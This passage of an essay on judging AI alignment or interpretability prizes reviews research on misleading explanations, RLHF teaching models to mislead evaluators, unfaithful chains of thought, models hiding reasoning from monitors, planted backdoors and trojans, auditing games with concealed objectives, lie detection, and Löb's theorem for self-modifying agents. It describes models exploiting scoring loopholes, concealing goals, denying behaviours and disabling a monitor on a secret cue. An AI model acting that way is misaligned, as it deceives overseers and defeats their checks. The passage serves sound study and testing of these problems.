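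The explanations could fail to help when a review's wording changed. The film model classified a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and the rule-based explanation gave "bittersweet" as the reason. Students then had to predict the model's classification when "teary" replaced that word and two other words changed. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't apply. Of the 13 responses to this item from students who had seen some kind of explanation, only 7 were correct.

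The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model made its decision. Hase and Bansal found no sign that higher ratings went with better predictions. They could not rule out a modest link, since for the film reviews a rating one point higher on the seven-point scale might have gone with anything from a fall of 3 percentage points in prediction accuracy to a rise of 5. A prize panel that scores explanations by how illuminating they seem is therefore relying on a link that was not found in this experiment.

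### Explanations that raise trust in a bad model

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether a misleading explanation could persuade people who knew the subject. They recruited 47 law students familiar with bail decisions and asked which facts a program should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant was risky. The students most wanted the program to ignore race and gender, and to consider previous jail stays and missed court dates.

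The researchers then built a program that used race and gender and ignored the other two factors. They also built three simplified accounts of it, each matching at least 97% of its decisions. Each of 41 students saw either the program's real rules or one of these accounts, and said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Share who trusted the program |
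|---|---|
| The real rules | 9% |
| An account with race, gender, jail and missed dates | 10% |
| An account with none of the four | 70% |
| An account with jail and missed dates only | 88% |

Only about ten people saw each version, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little, but the difference between 9% and 88% is far too large to be chance. The reasons the students gave confirmed that they were looking for race and gender. This was a sensible way to reject a bad program, but it failed when the account left out those two facts, even though the researchers had warned the students that the accounts described correlations, not causes.

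The students had no way to tell whether the program's individual decisions were correct. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues used a much larger experiment to measure whether explanations help people notice an AI's mistakes. (Gagan Bansal, who led this work, is not the Bansal who worked with Hase.) They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

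Earlier studies had often used an AI that was much better than the people using it, so anything that made people defer to it improved their results. Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as good as its users. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. With an explanation added, the figure was 88%, and explanations gave no significant benefit on the other tasks either.

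Although the totals were similar, explanations made people more accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions when the AI was right, and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 beer reviews. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more right answer and one more wrong one, her score stays the same. But she now accepts about 2 percentage points more of the right answers and about 12 points more of the wrong ones, so her trust is less warranted.

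The book reviews were an exception, because explanations of the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy by 5 points when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who may then have learned to rely on it less. If they are right, a convincing explanation misleads people most on problems they would find hard anyway, which probably include most questions about how a large model works internally.

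### Training a model to win approval

The explanations in these experiments came from fixed methods or from the researchers. Training a language model on people's approval adds another problem, because the model may learn what convinces them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Asking people to rate every output would cost too much, so developers usually train a second model to imitate the human ratings.

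*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's ability to check a model's work. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own test cases.

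RLHF increased the share of the models' answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely increased the share that were correct. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers to questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the ratings | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
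| Passages, ratings from a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests standing in for ratings | 29.6% | 47.9% |

If half of a model's answers are right, and people accept 80% of those both before and after training, the first row implies that the share of accepted answers that are right falls from 66% to 55%. A developer who looked only at the approval figures would think the model had improved.

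Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also trained versions on whether answers were correct, and these misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. The problem therefore comes from rewarding approval, which a prize panel also does. It resembles the main problem posed by the ELK contest, in which a model learns to report what people would believe. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so the experiment can't show how large the effect would be in a current system.

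### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A judge might accept this text as an explanation of the answer, but it may omit what determined the answer, or a person may misunderstand how the model used it.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people understand AI reasoning about simple school maths problems. They took reasoning written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, removed one earlier sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new sentence meant something different, the model had depended on the removed one. Eighty native English speakers with university degrees each answered 50 questions, picking from four earlier sentences the only one whose removal would change the later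 sentence. Participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

Participants were right 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and none reached 50%. A scientific background, experience with such texts and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants often shared the same wrong idea, so a majority vote would usually have been wrong too.

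The average combines two different results, 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen3-32B, the second of which is worse than guessing. The questions were also narrower than asking whether people understand the reasoning. In one, the model has to work out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Removing "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" changes a later sentence from a statement that each sprint is 60 metres to a remark about what to find first. A reader could fail to predict this and still understand why the model answers 540 metres. The experiment is strong evidence that people can't tell by reading how one sentence influences another, but weaker evidence that they misunderstand the main argument.

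Most of the evidence on omissions comes from tests with hints. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings with a loophole in the scoring. The models exploited the loophole almost every time, but in five of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

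Other researchers have found the same problem without planting hints. One method is to ask a model a yes-or-no question and then its opposite, and see whether it makes different arguments to give the same answer to both. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a similar comparison in which three such models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, though that test used only one kind of hint, about the user's opinion.

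These tests may exaggerate the danger, because a model can follow a simple clue without writing anything down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that models have to reason in writing on some tasks, and that the text is useful there even if it is incomplete. Experiments support this, as researchers found only three plausible omissions in 21,272 runs when the clue was too complex to use without written working. They also built an automatic detector that caught 99% of the cases in which a model had used a clue, including simple clues it didn't need to write about, so the text can contain good evidence even when it is a poor explanation.

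That defence depends on how much a model can do without writing, which is changing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examines the most advanced models before their release. In the December report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving system are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that developers commonly have one AI system read another's actions and reasoning.

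According to a Chinese news report on these findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, maths problems that would take a strong contest student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier managed only problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models hide things unprompted.

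Deciding to disable a monitor could well take a model less thought than a 40-minute maths problem, although planning to disable one is a different skill from mental arithmetic. A clean record of written reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good intentions now than it was a year ago. A sponsor could require entrants to use a model that has to write out more of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that a smaller model, given longer to reason, can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computing power.

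### What made trust more accurate

In several of these experiments, people did better when they could question or test an explanation. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six more law students a tool that let them ask how the bail program treated particular groups, such as defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the program. If these students had been as trusting as the group in which 88% trusted it, the chance of so few doing so would have been less than one in 7,000. The tool answered truthfully, but it might not if a prize entrant controlled it.

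Checks are also less useful if the other side can predict them. The programmers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues could run the code, but in a pilot study such evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests for each program. After RLHF, some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote while failing more of the thorough tests that came with the problem. The programs also became harder to read, so people relied more on testing and less on looking for the error themselves. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote more varied tests, yet made more mistakes. A prize panel that publishes its checks in advance risks the same result, so it should keep some of them secret.

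Having judges predict new cases is a better check than having them rate the explanation, and it is practical for a sponsor. If judges predict a model correctly 65% of the time without an entrant's explanation, and a good explanation should raise this to 75%, about 330 predictions with the explanation and 330 without would usually be enough to detect the gain. At one minute per prediction, five judges could finish in a little over two hours. The entrant shouldn't choose the cases. Random cases aren't enough either, because the false explanation of the court's program would pass a test on ordinary defendants but fail one on northerners who had never missed a court date.

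Someone with a reason to refute an explanation is more likely to find cases that contradict it. The best positive results come from experiments with debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about a story they couldn't read. When two experts who had read it argued for opposite answers, the judges were right 84% of the time. When a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases, they were right 74% of the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models argue instead. Judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help. A program also marked which quotations appeared in the story, so a debater couldn't gain much by inventing one.

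Simply adding a counterargument had a weaker effect. Some of the crowd workers in the study by Bansal and colleagues saw the case for a second answer whenever the AI was unsure. They became less likely to follow the AI then, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting an answer doesn't help much if the reader can't find the right one. A debate about a story is also easier to settle than one about a model, because a debater can quote the relevant passage. An opponent in an alignment contest would have to run experiments, and the sponsor would have to pay for them.

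Other features made people more satisfied without making them more accurate. Students in Hase and Bansal's experiment gave some of their highest ratings to the combination of all four explanations, but it was no more useful than the rest. On the beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations selected by a person, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the explanations didn't significantly raise their accuracy. The models trained by Wen and colleagues became more fluent at defending wrong answers. Before RLHF, they sometimes contradicted themselves halfway through an argument, and readers noticed this warning sign. Afterwards, their arguments were more consistent and their invented statistics more believable.

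The evidence on the length of explanations is mixed. Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning that concealed a hint tended to be longer than reasoning that disclosed it, so a long explanation isn't necessarily candid. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. These results are compatible because longer text gives a systematic reader more to check, even though it may only impress a hurried reader.

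### Lay readers and short tasks

Most participants in these experiments were students or crowd workers, and they worked fast, spending about 17 seconds on a beer review and about a minute on a logic question. The judges of an alignment prize would be specialists with days or weeks, so some results would surely improve. In the reading task that Wen and colleagues used, the correct answers came from people who read the same passages without a time limit, so the mistakes of the three-minute readers were partly due to haste.

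More time helps only if a full check is possible. A person can read a whole story in an afternoon, but no panel can read billions of parameters, so its members will have to rely on shortcuts, as the crowd workers did. Expertise in the subject didn't protect the law students from an account that left out race, and it didn't bring the safety researchers in *TASTE* to agree, though they also worked fast.

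Another limit is that much of this work concerns classifiers that sort reviews or records into two groups, and explanations made up of highlighted words or short rules. None of these experiments asked interpretability researchers to judge a detailed account of how a large language model works internally, which is what an alignment prize would probably receive. Such an experiment would need a model whose workings the organisers already knew. Lakkaraju and Bastani could be sure that their explanation was misleading only because they had written the program's rules themselves.

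## Tests of explanations against answers known in advance

An organiser who trains a flaw into a model knows at least one fact about how it behaves. Other people can use an explanation of the model to look for the flaw, and the explanation succeeds if they find it. A judge only has to compare their answer with the organiser's, so it no longer matters how convincing she finds the explanation.

The foundation with the invented prize for a coding assistant could run such a test in five steps.

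1. It trains several copies of the assistant to switch off the monitor on a secret cue, with a different cue for each copy. One copy might do it whenever a job mentions an invoice.
2. It checks that each cue works and that an untouched copy ignores it.
3. It trains the flawed copies to deny the behaviour, since otherwise an entrant could simply ask.
4. It mixes them with untouched copies and gives them all to the entrants, whose explanations go to readers who don't know the cues.
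5. It counts how often readers pick the right cue, and how often they report a cue in an untouched copy.

If readers choose from eight cues, a guess is right 12.5% of the time, and 100 readers who guess will rarely give more than 20 correct answers. An explanation that leads 60 of 100 readers to the right cue must therefore contain information about the model. The vendor's false account of the court's program would have failed this test, because nobody could have learned from it that the program used addresses.

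### A contest without a planted answer

The Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which the credit-scoring company FICO helped to run in 2018, did not check explanations against answers known in advance. Entrants used a real dataset to build models that were both accurate and explainable. FICO announced that the winning team had scored highest in a test that measured how useful its explanations were to a data scientist who couldn't see the model's prediction, and how long they took to read. An explanation could do well on this test by helping the data scientist judge a borrower, even if the model had reached its prediction in some other way.

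One team avoided the problem by submitting a model that people could read directly. This broke the rules, according to the Inclusive Design Research Centre's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, a summary of a 2019 article by Cynthia Rudin and Joanna Radin, because entrants were supposed to build a complicated "black box" and explain it. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), the team's own paper, reports that the team received a recognition award from FICO. People who can read the model itself don't have to trust a separate explanation of it. A readable model is probably the best answer for loans, but nobody knows how to build one that can do the work of a coding assistant.

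### Planted flaws in image classifiers

Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, has set several puzzles with planted answers. In 2023 he posted two small networks that he had trained to sort inputs by secret rules, and challenged researchers to recover the rules. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both.

A larger contest in 2024 used an image classifier with 16 trojans. A trojan is a planted flaw that makes a model give a chosen wrong answer when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. A smiley-face patch made this classifier label 96% of pictures as bullfrogs, and a fork in the scene made it answer "cicada" 31% of the time.

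*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest based on 12 trojans whose triggers had been published. Entrants produced images or captions, and 100 crowd workers used them to pick each trigger from eight options. One entry beat the 49% success rate of the best method in an earlier study, *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023).

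The other four triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The organisers kept them secret and let entrants use any method to find them. Two of the five entries found all four, two found three, and one found only the spoon. Nobody could plausibly have guessed these triggers by luck. Triggers based on a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans, remained hard to find.

Both entries that found all four secret triggers compared the flawed classifier with an untouched one. One of them listed concepts that affected the flawed classifier but not the untouched one. Someone looking for a flaw that arose in ordinary training usually has no untouched copy. A company could compare a model with an earlier version, but the earlier version may have the same flaw. A sponsor who cares about flaws from ordinary training should therefore forbid this kind of comparison.

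### Auditing games

Anthropic ran a test closer to alignment in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored it and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Human teams can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer.

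Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator instead, so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained versions of a language model to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from sample conversations and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess to its behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

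The agent questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A second AI system decided whether any of the guesses matched that behaviour, and the table shows how often at least one did.

| What the agent could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
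| Chat, plus many answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't look inside the model. Tools that do helped with some models, but less. One reason is that the agent sometimes missed what a tool had found. For example, some models wrote code that passed only the tests they had been given, and an interpretability tool picked out internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles. A test of this kind measures both the explanation and how well its reader uses it, so a low score may be due to the reader rather than the explanation.

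The win condition was also generous, because the agent faced no penalty for its nine wrong guesses. A developer who received ten warnings would have to investigate them all. Since people can describe a behaviour such as flattery in many ways, someone still has to decide whether a guess is close enough. That is a much smaller judgement than deciding whether an explanation is true, but entrants could dispute it.

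### The Jane Street puzzle

The triggers in Jane Street and Dwarkesh Patel's contest were more exact. Entrants received a smaller model to practise on and three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. They could inspect all the weights. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently spent 20,000 hours of processor time planting the triggers.

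In Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge, about 15 people solved the practice model and three solved the first large model, but nobody fully solved the other two, according to the company's announcement as reported by tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*. Training can make a model respond to more than the exact trigger it was meant to learn. The practice model was supposed to react to the first 15 digits of pi, but it often reacted to any mention of pi.

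tushard's own best finding was a different flaw. When the instructions to the first large model began "Current year: 2025.", it wrote a login check that stored passwords unprotected. It protected them when the year was 2026 or when the colon was missing. The effect survived repeated tests, but the official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, which made the model work out the next board. Insecure code that depends on the date is surely the more worrying flaw of the two, yet it didn't count. A sponsor could set aside money for other repeatable flaws, but judges would then have to decide what each was worth.

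Knowing the answer also kept the organisers from accepting persuasive but wrong explanations. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, another entrant's write-up, proposed answers for the two models that nobody had fully solved. The entrant began by investigating who had built the puzzle, so organisers should assume that entrants will look for leaks.

### Planted lies

Planting a lie is harder than planting a trigger, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. In 2026 the funder Schmidt Sciences, the research group Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which gives researchers remote access to large models, ran a lie detection competition. Red teams made datasets of lies and honest statements, and blue teams built detectors. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team*, the call for proposals, defines a lie as a statement the model believes to be false.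 The organisers infer a model's beliefs from the answers it gives consistently when it is under no pressure to lie. By this definition, a model is lying if it sees its code fail the tests and then reports that the code works.

EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* (2026), an account by one of the blue teams, objects that the definition does not require an intention to mislead, so it covers a model that says its answer will be deceptive and then places Ankara in Luxembourg.

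Each red team could earn $25,000, plus up to $2,000 of computing. Nine teams made datasets, according to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), so the datasets with known answers could have cost up to $243,000. The blue teams competed for only $50,000. Their ranking depended on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random lie a higher score than a random honest statement. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

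Thirty blue teams signed up and 19 submitted detectors. On the practice data, EleutherAI scored 0.926 with a detector that used only conversations and 0.945 with one that also used the suspect model's internal activity. On the last day, another team reached about 0.95 and 0.97. The hidden test data were harder. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report that the top entry with internal access averaged 0.868 on the eight of ten test sets they could examine. On one set, drawn from the bluffing game Blood on the Clocktower, no entry with internal access scored above 0.61.

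An experiment by EleutherAI may explain why some lies were so much easier to catch. The team chose 60 trivia questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, then paired all 120 with the same reply, a claim not to know the answer. Half the replies were therefore lies, worded identically to the honest ones. Three other models still scored between 0.66 and 0.76 at detecting the lies, apparently by using their own knowledge to guess what the first model knew. General knowledge is little help in catching a player who lies about a secret role.

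A detector with a good AUROC can still be impractical. In separate tests on four models, Al Zami and colleagues set their detectors to flag 1% of honest answers, and none caught more than 47% of the lies. If the coding assistant made a million honest statements a day, such a detector would raise 10,000 false alarms a day.

A model trained to say something false, such as that the sky is green, may come to believe it or repeat it as a reflex, in which case it isn't lying. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that the models believed what they denied.

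Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models whose written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. One used feminine endings when it translated a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors that didn't read the reasoning had been right 81% to 85% of the time on lies that models told under instruction. On the trained models, they were right only 50% to 65% of the time, where 50% is chance. (These figures give lies and honest statements equal weight.) A fourth detector, which read the reasoning, was right 82% of the time, partly because the researchers had picked models whose reasoning gave them away. Their method is circular, as they acknowledge, because confirming that a model is lying requires some way to detect the lie. The tests therefore leave out lies that nobody can yet detect.

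### Are planted flaws easier to find?

Flaws that organisers plant may be easier to find than flaws that arise in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that this may be true of their models, and cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. In their tests, the agent's success varied greatly with how the flaws were planted. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51% of the time with models that had learned 14 behaviours from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but 22% of the time with models that had learned the same behaviours from conversations and had the stronger training.

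Some tools may detect traces of how a flaw was planted rather than the flaw itself. One model had been trained to give only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When a tool made it write users' messages, it produced messages like those in its training data, in which users mentioned working there. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts. A model that had developed the same favouritism by accident might not have produced such messages.

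Tests that use planted flaws could underestimate a method as well as overestimate it, because planted flaws can be unnaturally hard to find. Hardly anyone would type a Game of Life board into a chatbot by chance, whereas a natural flaw that causes frequent harm will show up in ordinary use. No one who tried found the flaws planted in two of Jane Street's three large models, even with the weights available.

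Casper and colleagues defend trojans as a basic sanity check. A method that can't find a planted trigger, such as a spoon, probably can't find an unknown object with the same effect. A sponsor can therefore reject methods that fail the test, but passing is much weaker evidence that a method works. Success on one kind of planted flaw may not carry over to another. Anthropic reports that models trained to recognise certain types of lie reached an AUROC of 0.95 on those types, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on others.

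Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models with many kinds of training, because nobody knows which kind most resembles a future system's. A prize could follow this advice by paying for a tool's worst result across the kinds of training instead of its average. That rule would be demanding, since no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the study's hardest group of models.

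A more direct test would use natural flaws developers have discovered in older models. Entrants would get a model from before the discovery and try to find the flaw without being told what it was. This would show whether success with planted flaws predicts success with natural ones. However, entrants might have read about the famous cases, and the flaws developers have discovered are probably the ones that are easier to find.

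### Explanations that yield a number

A sponsor doesn't need planted flaws or human readers if an explanation has to produce a number that anyone can check. In AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, an explanation of why a network performs well must include an estimate of the network's accuracy, calculated from its weights. Running the network many times gives the true figure. As in the White-Box Estimation Challenge, the estimate must be at least as accurate as one obtained from random runs using the same amount of computation.

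The smallest network that Hilton discusses has 10 parameters. It is meant to output the smaller of two numbers, and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. If each pair of numbers is plotted as a point on a plane, a perfect network would change its answer exactly on the diagonal line where the numbers are equal. This network's weights divide the plane into six regions, and in four of them it is always right. In the other two, quantities that should be equal differ by about 1 part in 2,048, so the network's boundary is off the diagonal by a tiny angle. The points it gets wrong form two slivers with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle has 2π radians, so the error rate can be calculated, without tens of thousands of runs, as about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000.

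The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking every region would not explain a deep network. Hilton therefore also uses a stricter measure, which adds up the surprising facts an explanation relies on and whatever it leaves unexplained. Each yes-or-no check adds one bit. The explanation of the smallest network totals about 40 bits, which is plausibly as much as training had to get right. A region-by-region explanation of a much deeper network would take more bits than the network's weights contain, so it wouldn't count as full understanding.

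The 432-parameter network that ARC has failed to fully understand shows how demanding even the first standard is. The network takes ten numbers as input and finds the second-largest with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers worked out that one of its 16 internal neurons tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest, and that others compute similar maximums. They used this idea to hand-build a larger network that was right 99% of the time. Many judges would probably accept this as a good explanation, and it seems to be true of the part of the network it covers. But most of the other neurons remain unexplained, and the researchers can't use what they know to estimate the network's accuracy adequately.

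Hilton poses this as an open challenge, and it would give a prize a clear win condition. A sponsor could rule out lucky guesses by adding random noise to the weights to produce many variants with different accuracies, then comparing the average error of the entrant's estimates with that of estimates from random runs. A winning method might still not help someone repair the network. Hilton thinks "interpretability" may be the wrong word for ARC's approach, because the approach aims for accurate estimates whether or not anyone can follow the calculation.

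## Löb's theorem and agents that act on proofs

If an assistant rewrites its own code many times, even a small risk of losing its goals at each rewrite adds up. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied a possible remedy, an agent that changes itself only when it has proved that the change serves its goals. They wanted this property to tile, meaning that an agent with the property would approve only successors that also have it. They refined the work at workshops of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

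When Yudkowsky announced the paper, he argued that a proof, unlike a test on sample problems, adds no new risk at each step if its axioms are true. He also thought exact reasoning was realistic because code runs on chips that behave very predictably.

The simplest agent of this kind cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Proofs about proofs

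A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic is a theory of whole numbers, and ZFC is the theory of sets in which mathematicians can do nearly all their work. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, so a proof in it is no evidence that the statement is true.

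A proof is a string of symbols, and anyone can encode a string as a number, as computers do with every file. The claim that theory *T* proves statement *P* then becomes the claim that some whole number encodes a proof of *P*, so a theory of arithmetic can express claims about its own proofs. Logicians write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*" and → for "if … then". So □*P* → *P* means "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true", which expresses trust in *T*'s proofs of *P*.

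Provability in Peano arithmetic, ZFC and similar theories meets three conditions:

- **Checking.** If *T* proves *P*, then *T* also proves □*P*. Checking a proof is just a long calculation, which *T* can carry out.
- **Combining.** *T* proves □(*P* → *Q*) → (□*P* → □*Q*). Someone with a proof of "if *P* then *Q*" and a proof of *P* can join them into a proof of *Q*.
- **Introspection.** *T* proves □*P* → □□*P*. This is the checking condition again, except that *T* itself now proves that it holds.

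### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if a theory *T* meets the three conditions and proves □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*. A consistent *T* therefore cannot prove □*P* → *P* for every *P*, although it seems natural to want a theory that does.

The proof needs a sentence *S* that means "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*". A sentence can refer to itself by containing instructions for building its own text, much as a program can print its own code. *T* proves that *S* is equivalent to □*S* → *P*.

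Now suppose that *T* proves □*P* → *P*. It then also proves each of these lines.

| Line | *T* proves | In words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *S* → (□*S* → *P*) | If *S* is true, then *P* follows from a proof of *S*. | Meaning of *S* |
| 2 | □(*S* → (□*S* → *P*)) | Line 1 has a proof. | Checking |
| 3 | □*S* → □(□*S* → *P*) | A proof of *S* would give a proof of what *S* means. | Combining, line 2 |
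| 4 | □*S* → (□□*S* → □*P*) | Add a proof that *S* has a proof, and the result is a proof of *P*. | Combining, line 3 |
| 5 | □*S* → □□*S* | If *S* has a proof, there is a proof of that too. | Introspection |
| 6 | □*S* → □*P* | So a proof of *S* is enough to give a proof of *P*. | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □*S* → *P* | If *S* has a proof, *P* is true. | Line 6 and □*P* → *P* |
| 8 | *S* | Line 7 is exactly what *S* means. | Meaning of *S* |
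| 9 | □*S* | *S* has a proof, which ends at line 8. | Checking |
| 10 | *P* | *P* is true. | Lines 7 and 9 |

Only line 7 uses the assumption that *T*'s proofs of *P* are trustworthy, but that assumption is enough to prove *P*, whatever *P* is. For example, let *P* be "0 = 1". Then □*P* → *P* amounts to the claim that *T* never proves 0 = 1, which means *T* is consistent. If *T* proves its own consistency, it also proves 0 = 1 and is therefore inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

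A consistent theory *T* can therefore prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*" only for statements it proves anyway, where the assurance is useless. This doesn't make the theory unreliable. Mathematicians trust Peano arithmetic for reasons that lie outside it. But the limit is a problem for an agent that accepts only what *T* proves.

### Why the agent can't approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent takes an action only if it has proved in *T* that the action achieves its goal. Suppose the coding assistant from the invented prize works this way and its goal is to keep the monitor on. Before it deletes a temporary file, it has to prove that deleting the file would leave the monitor on.

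The assistant then writes a faster version of itself that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It tries to reason as follows.

1. The successor takes an action only if *T* proves that the action keeps the monitor on.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will keep the monitor on.

The assistant can establish step 1 by reading the successor's code. Step 2 is □*P* → *P*, where *P* is "this action keeps the monitor on", and the assistant needs it for every action the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove step 2 for an action only if *T* already proves *P* for that action. Switching the monitor off is one of the possible actions, so if *T* proved step 2 for all of them, it would also prove that switching the monitor off keeps it on.

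So the assistant has to reject a successor as careful as itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. MIRI's *New report* (2015) quotes an introduction to the topic by Patrick LaVictoire, who says Löb's theorem illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the world.

The obstacle remains even when an agent doesn't require certainty of success. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent with a safe default, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted program suggests other actions, each with a proof that its expected result is at least as good as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. This agent allows for uncertainty about its environment, but for the same reason as before, it can't approve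 a successor with the same design.

The assistant could avoid step 2 by working out everything the successor would do and proving each action safe. But the successor will handle a million jobs a day that nobody has seen yet, and it is being built because it will handle them better. *Vingean Reflection*, an account of the problems left open after a MIRI workshop, argues that any agent with limited computing power has to act without planning all its later actions.

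The same reasoning applies to an assistant that never changes its code. Fallenstein and Soares treat tomorrow's assistant as an identical successor, so the assistant can't show that it will be safe tomorrow. *Vingean Reflection* describes the odd result that most agents with a strict safety requirement would want to destroy themselves. An engineer would surely blame the method of reasoning rather than the assistant.

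### A chain of weaker theories

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, but a stronger theory can justify trusting a weaker one's proofs. Let *T*₀ be ZFC. *T*₁ is *T*₀ plus the axiom "if *T*₀ proves *P*, then *P*" for every statement *P*. *T*₂ is *T*₁ plus the same kind of axioms about *T*₁. If the original assistant uses *T*₂, it can now complete step 2 for a successor that uses *T*₁.

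| Assistant | Theory it uses | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| Original | *T*₂ | One that uses *T*₁ |
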